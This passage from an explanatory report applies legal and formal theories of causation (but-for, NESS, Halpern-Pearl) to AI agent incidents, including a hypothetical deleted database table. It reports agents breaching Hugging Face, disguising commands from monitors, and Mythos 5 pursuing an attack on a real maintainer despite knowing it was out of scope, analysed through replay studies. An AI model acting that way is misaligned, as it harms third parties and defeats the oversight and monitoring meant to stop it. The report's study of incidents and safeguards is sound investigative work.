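"Actual" means that the set can contain only conditions that held at the time. "Sufficient" means that the set was enough for the result, whatever else was or wasn't the case. "Necessary" means that the set would not be enough without the condition, as Wright made explicit in later wordings. The but-for test is much harder to satisfy because it requires a condition to be necessary for the result itself, given everything else that was present.

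### Applying the NESS test

To apply the test, an investigator chooses a set of actual conditions that were together enough to cause the loss, removes the contributor, and checks whether the rest would still be enough. The set doesn't have to include every actual condition, and it can leave out a competing cause.

| Contributor | Sufficient set | What is left without it | Still enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
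| V | V, C, T, N | C, T, N | No, because a model that checks leaves the table alone |
| C | V, C, T, N | V, T, N | No, because the agent might reach only a test copy |
| T | V, C, T, N | V, C, N | No, because nothing in the set asks for the removal |
| P | V, C, P, N | V, C, N | No, for the same reason |

All four are causes, and T is the important row. The system prompt did ask for the removal, but the set {V, C, T, N} guarantees the loss without including that request. Without T, the other three conditions don't guarantee the loss, because they don't establish whether anyone asked for the removal.

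A contributor needs only one suitable set to pass, so it doesn't help the operator's defence that T can be removed from the larger set {V, C, T, P, N} without any effect. To rule a contributor out, an investigator has to show that no suitable set exists. This is easy for the name of the project folder, because any set that is enough with the name is also enough without it. The name therefore never passes, and the test avoids the fault in the German formula.

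V and C are in both of the smallest sufficient sets, while T and P are in one each. The two tests differ on T and P because a condition passes the but-for test only when it belongs to every smallest sufficient set that was present. Every but-for cause is therefore also a NESS cause, so an investigator can run the simpler but-for test first and use NESS only for the contributors that fail it.

The finding about T should include two facts: the employee's instruction was a cause of the loss, and the company would have lost the table even without that instruction. A reader who sees only the first will assume that a better instruction would have saved the table.

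The test also assumes that both duplicate causes operated. Friedrich Toepel, a defender of the but-for test, suspects that a closer look at supposed cases of duplication would show that one cause took effect slightly before the other. Wright and Puppe answer that fires or doses of poison can combine before they reach the victim. The two instructions are more like these combined causes, since both are in the text that the model reads before it writes the command. But the model might have ignored one instruction if the other had been absent, and then the equation would be wrong.

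Wright (2021) says in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes* that academics now generally accept the NESS analysis, as do more and more of the courts that hear about it. However, West notes in *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* that an earlier survey by Wright cites no case in which a court expressly used the test. A report that might end up in litigation should therefore state the but-for results separately.

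### When many small contributions add up

In the two-fires case, each fire was enough on its own to cause the harm. Wright also considers polluters who each add too little to do any harm alone. West gives a version in which 26 discharges of one unit each flow into a river and kill some cattle, when 18 units would have been enough. Removing any one discharge still leaves 25 units, so none of the 26 passes the but-for test. Many courts also accept a condition as a cause if it was sufficient independently of the other conditions. That test counts each of the two fires as a cause, but it counts none of the discharges, because no single discharge was sufficient.

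Under the NESS test, all 26 discharges are causes. Any one of them plus 17 others makes 18 units, which is just enough to kill the cattle, and the 17 alone would not be enough. The test requires only one such combination for each discharge.

David Fischer, a critic of the test, finds it artificial to ignore the other eight discharges, which were also in the river. West replies that the test does the same in simpler cases of duplicate causes, where the set for one cause leaves out the other. This seems right, because if we can leave out P when testing T, we should also be able to leave out the eight discharges.

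Harm caused by many agents can have the same structure. Suppose 26 companies' shopping agents each send a heavy search to the same small shop at once, and the shop's server fails because it can handle only 17. Each company can truthfully say that the server would still have failed without its agent's search, so none of the searches was a cause under the but-for test alone. Each search was a cause under the NESS test.

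It may also be better to test what the agents have in common than to test each agent separately. If all 26 agents use one model, and its training made it send heavy searches where light ones would do, that tendency affects every search. The server would have stayed up without it, so the tendency passes the but-for test although no individual agent does. Similarly, about 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, and removing any one of them would probably have changed little. But they all came from runs that began after the restart of 7 July, and the restart easily passes the but-for test.

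An agent can take part in an attack without being one of its causes. If it achieved nothing that any other agent used, any sufficient set that includes it would still be sufficient without it. The number of causes among the 700 participants may therefore be much smaller than 700.

Unequal contributions are harder to test. In West's second version, one discharge has 20 units, 16 others have one unit each, and 18 units are still enough to kill the cattle. The large discharge is a but-for cause, because the small ones add up to only 16. The small ones are hard to count as causes even under NESS, because they can't reach 18 without the large discharge, which is enough by itself. Wright's solution is to divide the large discharge and combine 17 of its units with one small discharge. West finds this strained but correct, since the 20 units did include 17.

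Counting only part of an agent's contribution works for searches, because an agent that sends 20 searches has also sent 17. It doesn't work for contributions that can't be divided into smaller units. If one agent finds the only usable credential and sixteen others make suggestions, an investigator can't count part of the credential and would have to look at what each suggestion led to.

### Objections to the NESS test

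Fumerton and Kress argue that using "sufficient" to define a cause makes the definition circular. If a set of facts is sufficient for a result whenever those facts and the laws of nature together guarantee it, then a falling barometer is part of a set sufficient for a storm, even though barometers don't cause storms. Similarly, in the deleted-table case, the log entry recording the deletion would count as a cause of the deletion, because the way the database writes its log guarantees that the deletion took place if the entry exists. To exclude such cases, "sufficient" has to mean "sufficient to cause", and the definition of a cause then relies on the idea of causing.

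Wright agrees that the sufficiency must be causal and develops the point in a 2001 article, *Once More into the Bramble Bush*. But Wright denies that this is circular, arguing that people find out by experiment which way causation runs. Shortening a flagpole shortens its shadow, but changing the shadow does nothing to the pole. Sandy Steel answered that whoever designs such an experiment already has some idea of what causes what.

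Steel's answer is hard to avoid if the aim is to define causation. An investigator has a narrower aim and already knows that log entries follow deletions. West similarly concludes that the test's theoretical flaws don't make it useless in court. But the flaws do limit what the test can settle. If two investigators disagree about whether the system prompt alone would have led the model to delete the table, they disagree about whether {V, C, P, N} was sufficient. The NESS test can't resolve that, so they need evidence of how the model behaves. Fumerton and Kress press the objection hardest on preemption, where one cause takes effect before another can.

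A different objection is that the test requires laws of nature that nobody can state. There is no known law under which V, C, T and N guarantee that a table disappears, since the power might fail halfway through. The reply in Wright (1987), in *The Efficiency Theory of Causation and Responsibility*, is that people ordinarily rely on incomplete generalisations, such as "hitting a person on the nose often causes a nosebleed". Someone who uses one in a particular case is claiming three things:

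1. The condition and the result both occurred, and a generalisation connects things of those kinds.
2. The other conditions in the generalisation were present too, or at least there is no reason to think they weren't.
3. Whatever unknown conditions complete the law must also have been present, because this generalisation very probably applied and no rival explanation probably did.

For the employee's instruction, the generalisation might be that coding agents told to remove unused tables often delete tables that no local code mentions. The investigator confirms that the instruction and the deletion occurred, that the credentials worked, and that nothing else, such as a disk failure, explains the missing table. The investigator doesn't have to write out the full law, and Mackie makes a similar point when he says that one can know there is someone at the door without knowing who it is.

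The but-for test also needs general laws. Wright and Puppe argue that the only rational way to work out what would have happened without a condition is to apply such laws to the imagined case. Michael Moore, a philosopher of law, rejects accounts of causation that depend on general laws. Wright (2024) replies in *Moore on Causation and Responsibility* that Moore relies too much on personal intuition.

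The objection is more serious when chance is involved. Fumerton and Kress imagine a bomb that goes off when a radioactive atom decays. Somebody plants it in a house, and it happens to explode after five minutes. Planting it was obviously a cause of the damage, but no set of earlier conditions guaranteed an explosion, so the NESS test gives the wrong answer. The but-for test gets this case right, but both tests fail if a neighbour had also planted an ordinary bomb timed to explode a little later.

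This matters for language models because their output is usually partly random, so the same input can lead to a deletion in one run and not in the next. The deleted-table case avoids the problem by defining V as what the model did on the day, including any effect of chance. The problem returns if the investigator asks what caused V, because training may only have made the model likely to delete without checking. The but-for test still works if the model would have checked had it not been trained that way. If that is uncertain, the investigator can conclude only that the training raised the risk, and Wright observes that courts don't accept a raised risk alone as proof of causation.

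A similar gap arises when investigators lack the facts. West discusses *Fairchild*, a British case about a man who developed mesothelioma, a cancer, after several employers had exposed him to asbestos. Scientists could not tell whether one exposure had started the disease or several had together, so nobody could say which set of exposures was sufficient. An investigator is in the same position if an agent had three bad instruction files and nobody knows whether one was enough to mislead the model or all three were needed.

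The last objection is that far too many things pass the test. Fumerton and Kress describe a switchman who fails to pull a switch, so two trains collide. The collision also depended on nobody else, including Bill Gates, watching the switchman, and each of these absences is a necessary element of a sufficient set. In the deleted-table case, the database being switched on and the absence of a passer-by who might have unplugged the server also pass.

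Wright accepts that all of these are causes, and leaves the narrowing to the separate question of legal responsibility. When a kingdom falls for want of a horseshoe nail, Wright thinks it would be absurd to deny that the missing nail was one of the causes, even though it would be wrong to call it the important one. Fumerton and Kress largely concede the point and add that the test still excludes a great many things. Incident investigators therefore have a reason to list the contributors before running the test, and not to treat a contributor's passing it as a criticism of anyone.

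### Formal versions

Computer scientists have tried to make these ideas exact with structural equations like the one for the deleted table. Judea Pearl, who founded this approach, liked the intuition behind NESS but thought that the ordinary logic of necessity and sufficiency could not express it. Wright is sceptical of equations. In *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, Beckers (2020) shows that NESS and structural equations fit together well, because a structural equation can serve as one of Wright's causal laws.

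In Beckers's formal version of NESS, a set of values is sufficient for a result if the equation gives that result whatever values the other variables take. A contributor is a direct cause if adding it to some insufficient set of other actual values makes that set sufficient. It is an indirect cause if a chain of direct causes leads from it to the result. T is a direct cause of the loss because, when T = 1 is added to V = 1, C = 1 and N = 1, the loss is 1 whether P is 0 or 1. If T is left out of the set, the loss could be 0, because T and P could both be 0.

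The best-known formal definition comes from Pearl and Joseph Halpern. It exists in several versions, which Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, compares. In the 2005 version, a candidate is a cause of a result if it meets these conditions:

- The candidate and the result both actually occurred.
- There is some way of setting a group of other variables, not necessarily to their actual values, so that changing the candidate removes the result.
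- With the candidate back at its actual value, the result occurs under that setting. It also occurs when only part of the setting is in force, and when any of the remaining variables are held at their actual values.
- The candidate contains nothing superfluous.

The test for T sets P to 0. The loss is then 1 × 1 × max(0, 0) × 1 = 0 without the employee's instruction and 1 × 1 × max(1, 0) × 1 = 1 with it. With the instruction in place, the loss also remains if P returns to 1. T is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so is P. V and C pass the test without changes to any other variable. The 2005 definition and NESS give the same result for all four.

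The two definitions reach this result differently. Under NESS, the investigator only has to leave the system prompt out of the set. Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, the investigator imagines a system prompt that doesn't mention tables, although the actual one did. Beckers objects that a set containing such imagined values can't be the sufficient set that Pearl's intuition calls for.

NESS and definitions of the Halpern-Pearl type can disagree about whether something was a cause. Suppose a careless agent deletes a table whenever the agent is online, and a faulty script deletes the same table whenever the agent is offline. On the day of the incident, the agent is offline and the script deletes the table. Beckers gives an example with the same structure, in which most Halpern-Pearl definitions count the equivalent of the agent's carelessness as a cause. The carelessness would have decided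 whether the table survived if the agent had been online. NESS does not count it as a cause, because the agent did nothing that day. NESS seems clearly better here, and the example shows the risk of blaming a model for a bad tendency that played no part in the incident.

NESS also gives odd results when causes form chains. In another of Beckers's examples, Suzy and Billy can each throw a rock at a bottle, and Billy's rock hits only if Suzy's hasn't. If Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's rock breaks the bottle, a chain of NESS causes leads from Suzy's not throwing, through her rock not hitting and Billy's rock hitting, to the broken bottle. But the bottle would also have broken if Suzy had thrown.

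Beckers's counterfactual NESS definition, or CNESS, removes such cases by requiring a cause to make some difference. The contributor must be a NESS cause of the result along some path, meaning the variables linking the two. It must also have an alternative value that would not have been a NESS cause of the same result along that path or any part of it. Suzy's not throwing fails the second condition. Throwing would also have broken the bottle, through the variable for whether Suzy's rock hits, and that variable is already part of the path.

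The employee's instruction passes because T = 1 is a direct NESS cause of the loss and T = 0 would not be. If T were 0, the company would still lose the table because of P, but the missing instruction would not help delete it. P passes for the same reason, and V and C pass because changing either one prevents the loss. CNESS therefore agrees with NESS in this case too. It is less demanding than the but-for test, because a cause has to make a difference to how the result came about, but changing the cause doesn't have to prevent the result.

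One prominent definition, a revision that Halpern published in 2015, gives a different answer. It allows an investigator to hold other variables only at their actual values, so P has to stay at 1 or change together with T. Neither instruction is then a cause on its own, and the cause is the two together. With the same facts and the same equation, one investigator might therefore report that the employee's instruction was a cause, and another that it was only part of one. Investigators can prevent that dispute by naming the definition they used.

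## Handling safeguards that were missing or would have failed anyway

N, the fact that no approval step stopped the deletion, has so far counted as one condition, but it combines two. The scaffold had no confirmation step (G), and the operator had set its reviewing system to approve everything (R). Fixing only one would not have saved the table. An investigator needs a general way to handle omissions before deciding which of the two was a cause.

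Omissions are common in agent incidents. In the AISI test, nobody was watching the evaluation live, and in the Hugging Face case, staff investigated an alert on 27 June and let the run continue. In the deleted-table case, even the model's part, V, is an omission, because the model did not check whether anything used the table. An agent can act within seconds and with nobody present, so safety depends heavily on checks set up beforehand.

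It is hard to single out the operator's failure to add a confirmation step as a cause, because countless other people also failed to provide one, including every software company that didn't sell the operator one. The same problem arises when a plant dies because the gardener didn't water it, since the Queen didn't water it either.

A structural equation doesn't separate the omissions that matter from the rest. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, take a homeowner who goes on holiday in hot weather. The neighbour doesn't water the flowers, and they die. If D is 1 when the flowers die, H is 1 when the weather is hot and W is 1 when the neighbour waters them, then:

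D = H × (1 − W)

On the day, D = 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. Cool weather would have given 0 × (1 − 0) = 0, and watering would have given 1 × (1 − 1) = 0, so both the heat and the neighbour's failure pass the but-for test. So would the failure of everyone else who could have watered the flowers, if the equation had a variable for each of them. Philosophers agree about the equation here and still disagree about the neighbour:

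| View | Who holds it | Was the neighbour's failure a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions are never causes | Beebee, Moore | No |
| Omissions are genuine causes | Lewis, Schaffer | Yes, and so were the other neighbours' failures |
| Omissions have a secondary status | Dowe, Hall | Yes, but less of one than the heat |
| It depends on a norm | McGrath | Only if the neighbour ought to have watered them |

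The view that omissions are never causes would remove most missing safeguards from an incident report. It also depends on a clear distinction between doing and not doing, which Halpern and Hitchcock doubt exists. An action hero who survives poison gas by holding her breath can be described as doing something or as merely not breathing. R is ambiguous in the same way, because a system that approves everything is also a system in which nobody reads the requests, and a finding about R shouldn't depend on which description the report uses.

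### Limiting omissions by a duty or a norm

An omission usually counts as a cause only if somebody had a duty to act. Fumerton and Kress note that a person who sues over a failure to act must prove that the duty existed and that the omission caused the injury. McGrath's norms are broader than legal duties. They can apply to the neighbour who promised to water the flowers, or who saw them wilting and could easily have saved them. For an agent, the norm might come from a contract, the operator's security policy or the scaffold's documentation.

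The objection to letting duties decide which omissions count as causes is that it brings fault into a factual question. If nobody waters a flower, it makes no physical difference whether someone had promised to. An investigator who uses this test and reports that the scaffold supplier caused the loss by omitting a confirmation step has already assumed that the supplier should have built one, which the supplier may dispute.

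Halpern and Hitchcock use the equation to describe what would happen under each intervention, which people could in principle test, and a separate ranking to describe how normal each situation is. A change to the facts counts only if it leads to a situation at least as normal as the actual one. If people expect coding agents to check before deleting, then a change in which the model checks counts. Having a passer-by unplug the server would also have saved the table, but it doesn't count because it is less normal than what actually happened.

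Such a ranking is easy to abuse if it stays in the investigator's head.

The investigator should write down which norm applied and where it came from, since Halpern and Hitchcock point out that people can defend or criticise such choices on rational grounds. The investigator then uses the norm to select which omissions to test, and the equation to determine which of them were causes.

The norm should be what the party was required to do, not what it usually did. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a neighbour who agreed to water the flowers but is known to be unreliable. They suspect that people would find this neighbour just as blameworthy as a reliable one but less of a cause, and would hold the homeowner partly responsible for choosing such a person. Similarly, if an on-call team rarely acts on alerts and its habits set the norm, ignoring one more alert would hardly count as an omission.

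### The car with bad brakes

G and R are a double omission, in which two safeguards are missing or idle and neither would have prevented the harm without the other. The standard example is *Saunders System Birmingham Co. v. Adams* (Supreme Court of Alabama, 1928). A company rented a car to Bertie Green, and the car hit Adams, who sued the company for renting it out with defective brakes. The court held that the company owed both the driver and other people on the road a duty to inspect its cars with reasonable care.

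The evidence about the brakes conflicted. There was also evidence that Green had crossed a crowded junction at high speed without trying to brake. The court reversed the judgment because the trial judge had refused two instructions that the company was entitled to if the jury believed that evidence.

Law teachers usually simplify the case by assuming that the brakes were bad and the driver never pressed them. Neither omission then passes the but-for test, because the driver would not have used good brakes and pressing the bad ones would have had no effect.

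One way to choose between them is to look for preemption, where one contributor causes the harm before another can cause the same harm. In an example of Wright's that Halpern and Hitchcock retell, Paula poisons Victoria's tea, but Sharon shoots Victoria dead before the poison works. The shot killed Victoria, not the poison, even though she would have died without the shot.

The NESS test needs some care to handle this. The poisoned tea seems sufficient for Victoria's death, which would make the poisoning a cause. The natural reply is that death by poison also requires the victim to be alive when the poison takes effect, and Victoria wasn't. Halpern agrees in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) that this fact is critical, but doesn't see how it helps, because the test lacks a definition of "sufficient".

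A doctor could examine Victoria's body to find out what killed her. Two omissions leave no such evidence, so their order has to be established by argument. Wright (2025), in *Rethinking the Saunders braking case*, argues that braking is a process that needs several conditions, and that the cause is the first omission that irretrievably defeats it. In Wright's words, "You cannot cause the failure of an already failed causal process." If the brakes were bad, braking had failed before the driver had any reason to brake, so the defect was a cause of the injury and the driver's failure to brake was not.

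Wright also corrects the common account of the case, in which the brakes were bad and the company escaped liability because the crash would have happened anyway. According to Wright, the court found insufficient evidence of a defect. The court did write that the evidence didn't favour Adams, but it reversed because of the refused instructions. The opinion doesn't quote those instructions, so it only weakly supports any theory of double omissions.

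The opposing view treats the two omissions alike. Under the but-for test, neither was a cause, but both can count as causes if they are treated like the two fires. Fumerton and Kress think most criticism of Wright's theory leaves its core intact, but they find David Fischer's remarks on double omissions "telling".

### The confirmation step and the reviewer

The simple equation gives the opposing view's answer for the deleted table. It makes N equal to max(G, R):

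| Set to 0 | N | Table lost? |
|---|---|---|
| G only | max(0, 1) = 1 | Yes |
| R only | max(1, 0) = 1 | Yes |
| Both | max(0, 0) = 0 | No |

Neither G nor R is a but-for cause of the loss. Both are NESS causes, because {V, C, T} is not enough for the loss by itself, but adding either G or R makes it enough.

But the equation leaves out how approval works. A reviewer can approve a request only if the scaffold sends one. Let A be 1 if the scaffold asked for approval of the deletion and the reviewing system granted it, and 0 otherwise. Then:

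A = (1 − G) × R

N = max(G, A)

These equations give the same N as the simple one for every combination of G and R:

| G | R | A | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 × 0 = 0 | max(0, 0) = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | max(0, 1) = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 × 0 = 0 | max(1, 0) = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 × 1 = 0 | max(1, 0) = 1 |

The last row shows what happened. G = 1 was enough to make N = 1 whatever the value of A, so G is still a NESS cause. R could contribute only by producing an approval, and there was none (A = 0). No causal chain leads from R to the loss, so R was preempted and is not a cause.

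The 2005 Halpern-Pearl definition gives the same result. To show that R matters, an investigator has to imagine a scaffold with a confirmation step (G = 0). The definition also requires the loss to occur in that scaffold when A is held at its actual value of 0, but then N = max(0, 0) = 0 and the table survives, so R is not a cause. G is a cause, because changing it from 1 to 0 while A is held at 0 changes N from 1 to 0.

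The same kind of variable reverses Wright's verdict on the car. If we add "the driver pressed the brakes and they failed", which has the value 0, the bad brakes drop out instead of the driver's omission. Wright's reasoning needs a different variable. For the deleted table, it could be K, which is 1 if the missing confirmation step defeated a review that would otherwise have worked. Then K = G × (1 − R) and N = max(R, K). On the day, K = 1 × 0 = 0, so R is the cause and G drops out.

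| Analysis | Is G a cause? | Is R a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | No | No |
| NESS, simple equation | Yes | Yes |
| NESS, with A added | Yes | No |
| NESS, with K added | No | Yes |

If the scaffold supplier owns G and the operator owns R, the same facts can support a finding against either company, both or neither. The finding depends on how finely the investigator models the safeguard and which details the causal model includes. Halpern and Hitchcock accept that there is no single right choice of variables, though some choices are more appropriate than others.

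A is probably the better choice because it stands for an event that would appear in a log, whereas K stands for a judgement about whether a process could still have worked. It's also unclear that R defeated the review "irretrievably", as Wright's rule requires, because the operator could have changed the setting on any day before the deletion. Whichever model the report uses, it can state that the scaffold sent no request, that the reviewing system would have approved one, and that only correcting both would have saved the table.

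### Monitors and the people who answer them

Not every pair of missing safeguards is a double omission. Wright contrasts the brakes with a Florida case in which a jury held both Tesla and a driver liable for a fatal crash. The driver had bent down to pick up a phone, and the car let the driver override its automatic braking by pressing the accelerator. Either the driver or the automatic braking could have stopped the car alone, so each failure to brake was a but-for cause, assuming an attentive driver would have had time to stop.

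Tesla had also failed to make sure the driver watched the road. Wright counts that failure as a but-for cause only if a driver who was watching would have noticed the danger and braked in time. The same question applies to a monitor for AI agents, since an alarm prevents harm only if somebody acts on it.

OpenAI writes that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have caught the early activity and paged its security team "more than a day" before the agents breached Hugging Face. This claim about detection is fairly easy to check, because OpenAI can run the monitor on the saved transcripts. Tampering could complicate the check. METR found that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale, but OpenAI writes that the tampering it observed did not affect the logs its monitors use.

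To conclude that the missing monitor was a but-for cause, an investigator also needs a second counterfactual, that responders would have stopped the agents in time. Let M be 1 if there is no such monitor, and S be 1 if responders would let the agents continue after an alarm. Leaving out the other conditions, which all held:

breach = max(M, S)

This has the same form as G and R. If S is 0, adding the monitor changes the result from max(1, 0) = 1 to max(0, 0) = 0, so the missing monitor was a but-for cause. If S is 1, adding the monitor does not change the result.

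OpenAI's earlier responses are mixed evidence about S. The agents carried on after the sighting in May and the alert of 27 June, but responders took Artifactory offline on 5 July, the same day they found the compromise. On 19 July, responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 UTC, about five and a half hours after an alert at 12:03. At that speed, a day's warning would have been more than enough.

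However, the July responses followed an outage and an attack on OpenAI's own systems. An alarm on 9 or 10 July, before any visible damage, might have looked more like the one on 27 June. Staff who had just dealt with the compromise might also have been more cautious, so we can't determine the value of S from the record.

OpenAI has since changed the response as well, and now expects its teams to pause the activity if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. That rule would probably have led to a pause, because the activity was real. But an investigator who assumes both the new monitor and the new rule were in place changes two variables and can't credit the result to the monitor alone. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) likewise places a human response after several automated layers of monitoring.

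The pause would also have had to cover enough agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from several evaluation runs, so pausing only the run that set off the alarm might have left others active.

Uncertainty about each step compounds. Suppose an investigator is 95% confident that the monitor would have raised the alarm in time, and 50% confident that responders would then have stopped the agents. The probability that the monitor would have prevented the breach is 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, so it would more likely than not have failed. Reporting only the 95% would give readers the opposite impression.

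Safeguards that block actions automatically depend less on people. In OpenAI's "auto-review" mode, a second model checks certain commands before they run, and the mode either blocks a risky command or asks the user to confirm it. In preliminary tests, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript. For a blocked command, the investigator only has to show that the block would have held, but when the mode asks for confirmation, the outcome again depends on the user's answer.

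For each missing safeguard, a report should therefore state both what it would have detected and what people or software would then have done:

| Safeguard added | What it would have detected | What would have happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation step, with R unchanged | The request to delete the table | The reviewing system approves it, and the company loses the table |
| Human reviewer, with G unchanged | Nothing, because the scaffold sends no request | The deletion goes ahead |
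| Confirmation step and human reviewer | The request to delete the table | The reviewer refuses it, and the table survives |
| OpenAI's current monitor, with July's response practices | The agents' early activity, more than a day before the breach | Uncertain: staff let a run continue in June but stopped the runs on 19 July |
| OpenAI's current monitor and its 30-minute rule | The same activity | Probably a pause, which prevents the breach if it covers enough of the runs |

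## Testing causes by running the agent again

The employee's instruction (T) and the system prompt (P) are duplicative causes only if either one alone would have led the model to delete the table. This is an assumption of the loss equation, but an investigator of a real incident can often test it by running the agent again in a copy of the situation with one contributor changed. Few other accident investigators can do this. A road accident investigator, for example, can't send the same driver through the same junction a hundred times.

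### How a replay works

The investigator picks a moment before the harm and rebuilds the situation at that point, with the same model, system prompt, task, tools and files. For the deleted table, the investigator needs a copy of the production database and credentials for that copy. If a copy would be unsafe or impossible, as with the public internet, a simulator can generate the responses to the agent's commands.

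The investigator first runs the agent in the copy without changing anything. If the agent never deletes the table in these runs, the copy probably lacks something that mattered, and it's too early to use it to test contributors. If the agent does delete the table, the investigator changes only one contributor, for instance by removing the request about unused tables from the employee's task.

A single run of each version proves very little, because a language model's output is partly random. Suppose the agent deletes the table in 90 of 100 unchanged runs and in 88 of 100 runs without the employee's request. That difference could easily be chance, and the system prompt was evidently enough to make the agent delete the table most of the time.

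In the loss equation, V was what the model did during the incident. A replay measures how often the model does the same thing in the same position, so it can also help identify what caused V.

The starting point limits what a replay can test. If the runs begin just before the deletion command, the model has already read both instructions and may have settled on a plan, so an earlier contributor can look irrelevant even if it mattered.

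### The excess fraction

Let p1 be the rate of harm with the contributor present and p0 the rate without it. The excess fraction is the part of the first rate that goes away when the contributor does:

excess fraction = (p1 − p0) / p1

If 80 of 100 runs end in harm with the contributor and 20 of 100 without it, the excess fraction is (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 75%.

It's tempting to conclude that there is a 75% chance that the contributor was necessary, meaning that a harm which happened with the contributor would not have happened without it. This is the but-for test with a probability attached. Whether the conclusion is right depends on how the situations divide into four kinds, which nobody can observe directly because no single run shows both outcomes:

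| Kind of situation | Harm with the contributor? | Harm without it? | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed either way | Yes | Yes | a |
| Harmed because of the contributor | Yes | No | b |
| Protected by the contributor | No | Yes | c |
| Unharmed either way | No | No | d |

Then p1 = a + b and p0 = a + c. The probability that the contributor was necessary is b / (a + b), and the excess fraction is (b − c) / (a + b). The two are equal only if c is 0, meaning the contributor never prevents the harm. In the example, c = 0 gives a = 20 and b = 60, so both are 60 / 80 = 75%. But if the contributor protected the table in 10 situations out of 100, then a = 10 and b = 70, and the probability that it was necessary is 70 / 80 = 87.5%. Ignoring sampling error, the excess fraction is therefore a minimum for that probability.

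The calculation also assumes that both groups of runs contain the same mix of situations. Replays can achieve this because the investigator decides which runs get the contributor. A comparison of past runs may be confounded, meaning that the groups also differ in some other way that affects the harm.

Excess fractions for different contributors don't have to add up to 100%, so they are not shares of the blame. In the deleted-table case, V and C would each score 100%, because removing either one would save the table. Methods for calculating shares, such as Shapley values, need a separate justification.

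### AISI's replays of the Mythos 5 attack

In October 2026, AISI and Anthropic each published replays of the worst run from the July test, in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. Both examined whether the model would have held back if it had recognised that the project's maintainer was a real person.

Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI used compaction, in which a summary replaces the record of a long run and the model continues from there. They produced a summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, edited it, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access supplied the results of the model's commands.

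The edits consisted of up to 16 clarifications. Some stated that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets, or that the attack would have consequences for real people. Others removed details that Mythos 5 had cited as signs of a simulation. AISI picked the clarifications at random and ran 25 samples with each even number of them from 0 to 16, for a total of 225 runs per model.

A run counted as a continued attack if the model completed, attempted or prepared for a harmful action against the maintainer. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications, and its rate of continued attacks did not fall as the number of clarifications rose. The excess fraction for the missing information is therefore about zero from this starting point.

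The model had processed the information, though. AISI stopped the task and asked it directly about the attack. After about four clarifications, the model answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but it still attacked when AISI let it continue.

AISI also added a section telling the model not to attack, in addition to all 16 clarifications. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%). The excess fraction for the absence of that section is (1 − 0.12) / 1 = 88%. With so few runs, the true attack rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 31%, which puts the excess fraction between about 69% and 97%.

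This result suggests that a clear prohibition would have helped. AISI had not specifically told the agents to leave the open internet alone, so the result bears on its own part in the incident. But the added section also included a reminder that the maintainer was real and an instruction to undo what the model had already done, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the prohibition. These runs also don't show how well one line in the original task prompt would have worked without the 16 clarifications.

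The original summary also called the real people "personas" and described parts of the real environment as simulated, which may have contributed to the attack. AISI corrected these errors in every replay, including those with no clarifications, so the replays don't measure their effect. They do show that Mythos 5 would continue the attack without them.

The mistaken belief may have been more a result of the attack than a cause of it. Mythos 5 treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human developers often keep such files. Every clearly invalid argument that AISI found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. AISI questioned the model after each turn in 25 runs, and as the attack went on, the model more often answered that the maintainer was simulated. In 18 of those runs, a second model judged that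 the new evidence pointed against any link between the maintainer and the task, and in only one run it judged that the evidence favoured a link.

AISI calls this pattern "motivated reasoning" and suspects that training favoured conclusions that let the model finish its task, though it acknowledges that its evidence about training is indirect. If AISI is right, this would also explain the replay result, because correcting a belief that the model adopted to justify an attack wouldn't necessarily stop the attack.

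An operator can also supply the false belief. In four other incidents Anthropic investigated, the operator told Claude during an evaluation that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. A replay of those incidents would have to change what the operator told the model, and it might well give a different result.

AISI ran the same replays on other models. Across ten models, 42% of runs continued the attack. Two OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and three more from Anthropic (Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) often attacked in conditions where they said, when asked, that an attack would hurt real people. Opus 5.5 did not attack. The gap between the models' answers and their behaviour depended partly on the question. When AISI asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus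 5. The other models were continuing an attack that Mythos 5 had begun, so the runs can't show whether they would have begun one themselves.

### Anthropic's replays

Anthropic replayed the run from several points. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points. That fell to 13% when Anthropic rewrote part of the model's earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. But in replays from the middle or late part of the attack, Mythos 5 stopped on its own only 2% of the time, and only 5% of the time when the edited transcript showed that it was dealing with real developers.

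| Mythos 5 replays | What changed | Attack rate before the change | Attack rate after it | Excess fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from early points | The model's reasoning notes possible harm to real people | 83% | 13% | 84% |
| Anthropic, from the middle or late attack | The transcript shows that the developers are real | 98% | 95% | 3% |
| AISI, from just before the code submission | The summary contains 16 clarifications | About 100% | 100% | About 0% |
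| AISI, from the same point | The summary also tells the model not to attack | 100% | 12% | 88% |

The 84% and the zero don't conflict, because AISI's starting point is comparable to Anthropic's later ones. Mythos 5 had already posted a first attempt on the project's public page by that point. In both sets of replays, evidence that the target was real made little difference once the attack was under way. Anthropic suggests that the model builds up a kind of "momentum".

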